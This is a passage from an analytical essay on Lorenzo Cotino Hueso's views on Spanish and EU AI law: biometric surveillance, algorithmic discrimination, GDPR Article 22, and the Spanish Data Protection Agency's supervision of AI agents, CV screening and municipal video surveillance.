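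Spain transposed the directive in Organic Law 7/2021, which Cotino calls practically a copy and paste. He cites the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, which stated in guidance of May 2022 that a national law cannot authorise biometric processing if it merely repeats the directive's article on sensitive data. Some Spanish scholars thought the 2021 law might be enough, but Cotino concludes that Spain had no valid legal basis for any specific AI biometric identification system, public or private.

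He thinks Parliament could fill the gap by passing one framework statute that sorts biometric uses into categories and sets the conditions and safeguards for each. A short law could then authorise a particular system by referring to the right category. The safeguards he discusses include a published impact assessment, where possible, and confirmation of each match by two people. The police could keep some details secret, but the public would still learn that a system exists, what it is for and where to complain.

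Consent can seldom replace the statute here either. Employees are rarely free to refuse, and consent is void if the processing is disproportionate. Private security is more disputed. The AEPD had fined the supermarket chain Mercadona for scanning customers in search of people with restraining orders. Simón, later Cotino's co-editor, called it "aberrant" to claim that private companies could justify such systems by the public interest. Cotino thought such a justification would be very difficult, but he did not rule out a statute allowing these systems.

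### The case for a complete ban

Many institutions and campaigners wanted more than this. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, jointly called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in public spaces, whoever used it. They warned that remote identification would end anonymity in those places. The civil campaign Reclaim Your Face also demanded a ban, and the European Parliament clearly favoured prohibition that October. Some American cities, including San Francisco and Boston, had already passed their own bans.

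Cotino argues that biometric technology is too varied to accept or reject as a whole. Unlocking a phone has little in common with tracking someone through a protest, so he thinks the law should depend on who uses a system, where, for what purpose and how long the data are kept. He accepts that practices like those in China should be rejected outright. For other uses, he thinks bad legislation and inaction also do harm, because they deprive society of useful tools in security, health and other fields.

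Supporters of a ban were mostly concerned with public spaces and did not object to a phone that recognises its owner, so the point about variety does not really answer them. They argue that scanning the crowd is itself harmful. A statute can shorten the watchlist, but the camera must still scan every face to find the few people on it. Cotino accepts much of this when he writes that capturing the data affects people's rights even if the system deletes it at once. Detailed rules can reduce errors and misuse, but they cannot preserve people's anonymity while the cameras are running.

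In practice, Cotino is closer to the campaigners for a ban than his subtitle suggests. If every system needs its own precise statute and Spain has none, the systems are unlawful today. But a European ban would bind future Spanish majorities, while Cotino would let parliament authorise a system after a proper public debate. He admits that governments tend to legislate on security after attacks, and he is mostly critical of parliament's work so far. His solution therefore depends on parliament doing better than he says it has, and a supporter of a ban could reasonably prefer not to wait for that.

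### Discrimination and AI in the courts

Errors in facial recognition are one example of algorithmic discrimination. Cotino Hueso (2023) argues in *Discriminación, sesgos e igualdad de la inteligencia artificial en el sector público* that most such discrimination will be "by error", without any intention to treat a group worse. If a public system deliberately uses a protected trait such as ethnic origin, he generally requires a statute with safeguards and very strict judicial review. Proxies are harder to deal with, because data such as a postcode can stand in for the trait. He would require the person affected to provide some initial evidence, after which the public body would have to show that its system does not discriminate. This is probably his most useful proposal on discrimination, since only the public body has the data. Law 15/2022, the equal-treatment statute, shifts the burden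 of proof in a similar way for discrimination in general. Its article on algorithms is as weak on bias as it is on impact assessments, because public bodies are only to favour mechanisms that reduce bias where technically feasible. A claimant may therefore find the general rule on the burden of proof more useful than the article on algorithms.

Cotino is more optimistic about courts. He told the justice committee that he favours AI that helps judges with their rulings, not just with case management, and thinks it could improve justice. He noted that the AI Act classifies such systems as high-risk but provides for them. This argument is weak by his own standards, because he had insisted in the biometrics debate that listing a system as high-risk does not make it lawful. A Spanish decree-law of December 2023 supports his position more strongly. It allows software to draft all or part of a judicial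 document at the user's request, lets the judge change the draft freely, and gives it no effect until the judge validates it. A busy judge could still approve drafts without much thought, as an official might simply click "accept".

### Sandboxes and the Council of Europe convention

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which suppliers develop and test a system under an authority's supervision before they sell it. The Act requires each member state to have at least one. According to Cotino Hueso, participants who follow the agreed plan avoid administrative fines but remain liable for any damage. They may reuse personal data collected for another purpose if they need it for a system that serves a substantial public interest, for example in health or the quality of public services. At the end they receive a report that can help them pass the conformity assessment. The supplier of the council's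 benefits system could use a sandbox to find errors before they affected real applications. Spain set up a pilot early, by a royal decree of November 2023. It gave firms useful practice with the high-risk requirements, although these could still change because the Act was a draft.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, was drafting a treaty on AI at the same time. Cotino Hueso (2023), in *El Convenio sobre inteligencia artificial, derechos humanos, democracia y Estado de derecho*, analysed the draft of December 2023 and expected it to add "lyric" to the "prose" of the AI Act. He admitted that it created few precise duties and that EU law already gave stronger protection on most points. He valued its reach because its principles and its duty to assess risks were not limited to high-risk systems, and its guarantees extended to AI that substantially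 informs a human decision. Those guarantees would help fill the gap left by the word "solely" in GDPR Article 22. In Spain, a ratified human rights treaty also guides the interpretation of constitutional rights, so a judge could make substantial use of a broadly worded principle.

The Framework Convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members. The final text disappointed Cotino on at least one point. He had welcomed the prospect that it would apply at least partly to national security, but states do not have to apply it there. They can also choose whether to apply its principles and obligations directly to private companies or address those risks by other measures. The final text kept the broad coverage of public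 bodies, which are his main concern.

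## Data protection law and AI supervision at the Spanish Data Protection Agency

As president of the AEPD, Cotino has based its role in AI on the argument that data protection law applies in full whenever an AI system processes personal data, whatever the AI Act adds. Cotino Hueso (2025) acknowledged in *Protección de datos en IA. Nuevos problemas a resolver*, a talk he gave in the Canary Islands that November, that Spain had not yet settled which authorities would enforce the AI Act. Without waiting for that decision, the agency had already assumed that it was competent wherever someone processes personal data. He added that the systems with the greatest social or legal impact usually process such data.

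The AI Act supports his argument, since it expressly leaves the GDPR intact. The GDPR is also broader in some respects. For example, it covers BOSCO even if that program is too simple to count as AI under the Act. The argument matters more now that the AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed. *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (de la Serna, 2026) reported that the delay affects protections against tools used in employment and migration. Until those protections begin, job applicants scored by software must rely mainly on the GDPR.

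Cotino's argument applies even when the training data is not personal. A company could train a recruitment system on anonymous files, but if the system then rates a particular woman unsuitable for a job, that rating is personal data about her. He also warned that anonymous data may not stay anonymous, because AI systems are good at combining information and reconstructing profiles.

The argument depends on what counts as personal data. Cotino noted that a proposed EU reform of the GDPR would revise that concept and relax some of the rules on specially protected data. He thought the reform might bring legal certainty, but if some data ceased to be personal, data protection law would no longer apply to them and the agency would lose jurisdiction over them. The law already fails to cover some of the group harms that concerned him as a scholar. A system that distributes resources between districts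 using only aggregate figures could disadvantage a whole neighbourhood without processing anyone's personal data.

### Five CVs out of sixty

Lawyers have traditionally read the word "solely" in GDPR Article 22 to mean that no human takes part in the decision. Cotino thinks this reading is too narrow. In his example, software picks five CVs out of sixty and a person chooses among the five. The person formally makes the decision, but the software has largely determined it. He said recent rulings of the EU Court of Justice had extended Article 22's protection to substantially automated decisions.

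He did not name the rulings. The leading one is *SCHUFA*, from December 2023, about a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman credit after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

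*SCHUFA* supports Cotino's broad reading, but in his example nobody looks at the fifty-five rejected CVs, so the decision is arguably automated for those applicants even on the traditional view. The broad reading matters more if the software ranks all sixty and a manager looks at every CV but almost always follows the ranking. The result under the Court's test then depends on how much the manager relies on the ranking. An applicant can hardly prove this from outside, so an authority would have to examine the employer's records.

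Cotino drew three safeguards from his reading: greater transparency, an explainable system and effective human oversight. People should know what data an organisation uses about them, for what purpose, and how the system works. The Court went further on explanations in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data in a form she can understand, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests.

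Cotino Hueso requires oversight by a trained person who knows enough to question the result and does not simply approve it. Where Article 22 applies, a decision must have safeguards and also fall under one of the exceptions, which for a public body usually means that a law authorises it. On his broad reading of the article, many systems that public bodies describe as mere support for officials would therefore need such a law. He did not dwell on this consequence in the talk, but it is close to what he had argued as a scholar.

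### Who checks the checker?

Cotino conceded that some systems are too complex for one person to understand fully, and that overseers may need other automated systems to audit them. He gave the example of deepfakes, which people can hardly detect without technical help. He returned to the point in May 2026, arguing that AI would require more human control but that supervision would have to be automated, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (2026).

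These two claims are compatible if the tools and the people do different jobs. Software can compare error rates across thousands of files, which no official could do by hand, while a person still reviews the case of anyone who complains. A second program that approved the individual results of the first would be harder to defend, because the official would have two systems to understand and the applicant would be no closer to having a person review the case.

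In the Canary Islands talk, Cotino also said that a robust, audited and transparent system can be more objective than some human decisions, so in some contexts the law might reasonably require people to justify departing from its recommendation. Officials already have to give reasons when they contradict a technical report. But this suggestion is harder to reconcile with effective oversight, because an official with hundreds of files would have to explain every disagreement with the system but no agreements. That would encourage the automatic approval he objects to. Requiring reasons in both cases, or requiring checks on a sample of accepted recommendations, would reduce this bias.

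### The agency's agenda

The agency has to do this work alongside a fast-growing caseload. *Cyber monday flash* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm ECIJA, gives the main figures from the AEPD's annual report. The agency received 30,931 complaints in 2025, 64% more than the year before, and imposed more than €48 million in fines. Proceedings over data breaches rose by 157% and accounted for nearly 40% of the total fined. In the prologue to the report, *Memoria 2025*, the agency says that AI and the growing number of European regulations are considerably widening the work of data protection authorities.

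Cotino said in the Canary Islands that the agency rejects more than 90% of complaints because they lack sufficient grounds. If that rate held for all of 2025, about 3,000 complaints went further. Complaints are also a poor way to find the imperceptible harms that worry him most, so the agency has good reason to work on prevention.

The agency's strategic plan for 2025–2030 began with more than two hundred proposals from its units. More than five hundred people and organisations then took part in a public consultation. The published plan has about forty-five to fifty objectives, and one of its main themes is responsible innovation. It also commits the agency to an "IA first" policy, which the AEPD's *Política general para el uso de IA generativa en procesos administrativos* describes as promoting the safe and responsible use of AI wherever possible.

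Cotino defends the policy by comparing AI to electricity, arguing that nobody would accept a hospital that refused to use it. In November 2025 the agency was finishing an annex that assessed more than twenty-five uses of AI, many of them common in other public bodies. For each use, the agency identifies the risks and legal requirements and assigns responsibilities. The policy also sets procedures for proposing a new use, putting it into service and handling incidents. The agency had approved the policy by late May 2026.

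The comparison with electricity fits drafting and translation better than decisions about people, which may have to be explained to those affected. The annex is more persuasive than the comparison because it assesses each use separately, as Cotino had proposed for public algorithms in general.

He also wants public bodies to prepare better before they buy a system. Some data protection officers, who advise an organisation on compliance, have proper resources, while others hold the title almost as a formality and may be the last to hear about a new system. Small administrations also lack the technical capacity to negotiate with large suppliers. Cotino pointed to Dutch municipalities that drew up common contract clauses for automated systems, and those clauses later influenced European models. He said the contract should specify how the supplier may use the data and how the public body can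 audit it, because a general promise to obey the law is not enough.

### Training models with personal data

Cotino wants new legislation on suppliers' use of data. For example, a company hired by a public body to filter CVs may also use them to improve its model. Cotino considers this unacceptable without a proper legal basis. In the public sector, using data for a new purpose requires clear legal authority. Private employers also face difficulties, because consent is often invalid at work.

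The same rule restricts public bodies that want to train systems on their own data. Cotino said that if legislators really want innovation, they must take responsibility and create clear rules that allow this with safeguards. ECIJA's *The AEPD requests "clear" regulations on the use of personal data* (2026) reports that he called for clear rules again in May 2026, at a meeting the International Association of Privacy Professionals organised with Google, a compliance association and the host law firm. According to apd.cat, he addressed the request to the EU.

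Everyone at such a meeting can agree that the rules should be clear, but companies that train models would like to know that they may use the data they already have, while the people whose data it is may want a clear right to refuse. Cotino has been more specific about the public sector, where he wants a law to authorise each new purpose for using data, than about what private developers should be allowed to take from the internet.

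### Generative AI and agents

The agency has given advice on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, without waiting for those rules. In a January 2026 note on other people's images, summarised in ECIJA's *Spain* (2026), it warns that AI can turn a photograph into credible content that is easy to reuse and spread. The harm can begin before anyone publishes the result. This matters legally because someone who uploads a colleague's photograph for a private joke may think nothing has happened until they share it.

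In separate recommendations that month, the AEPD (2026) advised organisations to show users when they are dealing with an AI and to display notices where human review is mandatory. It also recommended that they use encryption and access controls, and isolate critical systems from other networks, especially the internet. A notice can remind employees to check a draft, but they also need the time and knowledge to do so.

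AI agents are harder to fit into data protection law because they take actions as well as produce content. An agent that books a business trip might read an employee's email, remember their preferences and send their passport number to an airline. The GDPR assigns most duties to the controller, who decides why and how to process the data, and fewer to the processor, who handles data on the controller's behalf. When one agent uses several outside services, it may be unclear which company has which role.

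The agency published guidance on agentic AI on 18 February 2026. According to Iglesias's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, the agency requires a specific analysis of these roles and expects the controller to design and document data flows. Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* adds that the guidance offers a framework, without trying to settle any particular case, for processing that changes when a system plans, consults tools, uses memory and acts. The guidance develops Cotino's earlier advice, given in the Canary Islands, to trace the data through all the suppliers involved.

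In October the agency issued ten recommendations for ordinary users of AI agents. According to Zahinos González (2026), in *Saltan las alarmas por las posibles vulneraciones de seguridad de la IA*, they cover permissions, memory, history and privacy. The agency advises users not to give agents permanent authorisations and to review what an agent has stored about them (Europa Press, *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA*, 2026). The advice is sensible, but it protects only people who follow it. Third parties, such as a colleague whose messages are in the user's inbox, do not choose the agent's settings, so the February guidance for organisations is likely to matter more for them.

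### Three warnings before launch

The agency used its preventive powers in three cases in the autumn of 2026. The GDPR allows it to warn an organisation that planned processing may break the law, so that the organisation can change the project before it starts. A warning is neither a fine nor a finding that the organisation has broken the law.

The first warning went to a company that planned to use AI to analyse CVs, score candidates and possibly rank them, for recruitment and internal moves. The company had told its staff about the tool but had not yet used it. The AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026), published on 23 September, explains that the system could directly influence access to jobs and promotion. The company therefore had to assess the risks and, if they were high, carry out a data protection impact assessment before using the tool. It also had to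 tell candidates and employees clearly what part the tool played.

The company had replied that a person would make the final decision, but the agency did not accept that this was enough. According to El Derecho's *La AEPD recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en análisis de CV* (2026), the person must be able to assess the score critically and reach their own decision. Whether Article 22 applies would depend on how the tool actually worked and how much the person intervened. Sáenz's *Qué exige la AEPD antes de usar IA para cribar candidaturas* (2026) also lists verifiable audits among the agency's requirements, and these would provide evidence of how managers use the scores.

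The agency's position is similar to the one Cotino illustrates with the sixty CVs, but more cautious. He argues that Article 22 should cover substantially automated decisions. The agency left the question open until someone could examine the facts, which is reasonable for a tool that nobody had yet used.

On 6 October the AEPD (2026) announced warnings to two town councils that planned to add AI to their video surveillance. One project included facial detection or recognition. The other would detect people and vehicles and let operators search for a person by clothing, hair, sex or age group, or from a photograph. The agency said that data protection law does not prevent councils from using such technology, which can support security, but that its availability does not justify its use. A council needs a specific purpose and must show that the system is necessary and proportionate. It should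 also build in data protection from the start, including when it chooses what to buy.

The second project shows why focusing only on faces would be a mistake. An operator can search hours of recordings for a woman in a red coat and follow her across a town without identifying her face. The reasoning about purpose and necessity still applies to that search, even if the stricter rules on biometric data do not.

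Early warnings are particularly useful with public bodies because Spanish law does not let the agency fine a town council. The agency can declare a breach and order corrective measures, but by then the council may have spent its budget on the cameras. Cotino had made the same argument in the Canary Islands, saying that prevention works much better than trying to correct a project after a large investment. The main measure of these warnings' success will be whether the councils and the company change their plans.

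### Who supervises what

None of these three cases depended on the AI Act's own supervision system, which is still incomplete in Spain. The central body is the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), which the government created in 2023 and attached to the ministry responsible for digital transformation. AESIA is meant to check AI systems as products, while the AEPD checks what organisations do with personal data, so both can examine the same recruitment tool.

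For high-risk systems in policing, migration, border control and justice, the AI Act requires each member state to choose as market supervisor either its data protection authority or another body that meets equivalent conditions of independence. In 2025, Cotino pointed out that the law does not guarantee AESIA's independence. The GDPR does guarantee the AEPD's, and forbids it to take instructions from anyone. Independence matters most when the government uses the system, because an agency attached to one ministry might have to investigate another.

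The government tried to settle the division of supervisory work in an AI bill. La Moncloa's presentation of the bill, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, describes AESIA as the "arbiter" among existing authorities. The AEPD would have dealt with some banned systems and with areas such as migration and identification. The General Council of the Judiciary, which governs judges, would have supervised AI in the justice system. The Bank of Spain and the securities and insurance supervisors would have covered their own sectors.

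The government argued that Spain did not need a new network because it already had authorities that knew each sector. The bill would also have set penalties and provided for sandboxes. An AI delegate inside the central administration would have trained staff, helped ministries start projects and advised on procurement and impact assessments. The government also promised an inventory of the central administration's AI systems. Cotino had long argued that citizens should be able to see such an inventory.

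ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported in June that the bill worried the head of the data protection authority, and quoted the warning that "society must be vigilant". The bill gave reason for concern because the AEPD, an independent authority, would have shared supervision with an arbiter that lacked the same legal guarantee of independence. The bill could not have taken away the AEPD's powers under the GDPR, but it could have left companies and citizens unsure which authority to approach first. The government's answer was that specialist bodies should supervise what they know. That argument is strong for banks and insurers but weaker for public administration, where independence from the government is as important as expertise.

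Parliament never resolved the dispute. On 5 October 2026, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called a general election for 29 November. *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario* (Caballero, 2026) listed AI regulation among the legislation that would not pass, and *La IA ya no está en el horizonte* (González Senosiain, 2026) confirms that the bill lapsed because parliament was dissolved. The latter also notes that a separate rule took effect on the day of the announcement, requiring companies to explain in writing the algorithms involved in decisions about each person's employment.

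The lapse of the bill leaves doubts about AESIA's power to impose penalties. The AI Act sets maximum fines but leaves each member state to lay down its own rules on penalties, and Spain's were in the bill. A company fined by AESIA would have a serious argument that no Spanish statute authorised the fine. The AEPD does not have this problem when it fines a company for breaching the GDPR. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported that AESIA had been fully able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, which is probably too simple.
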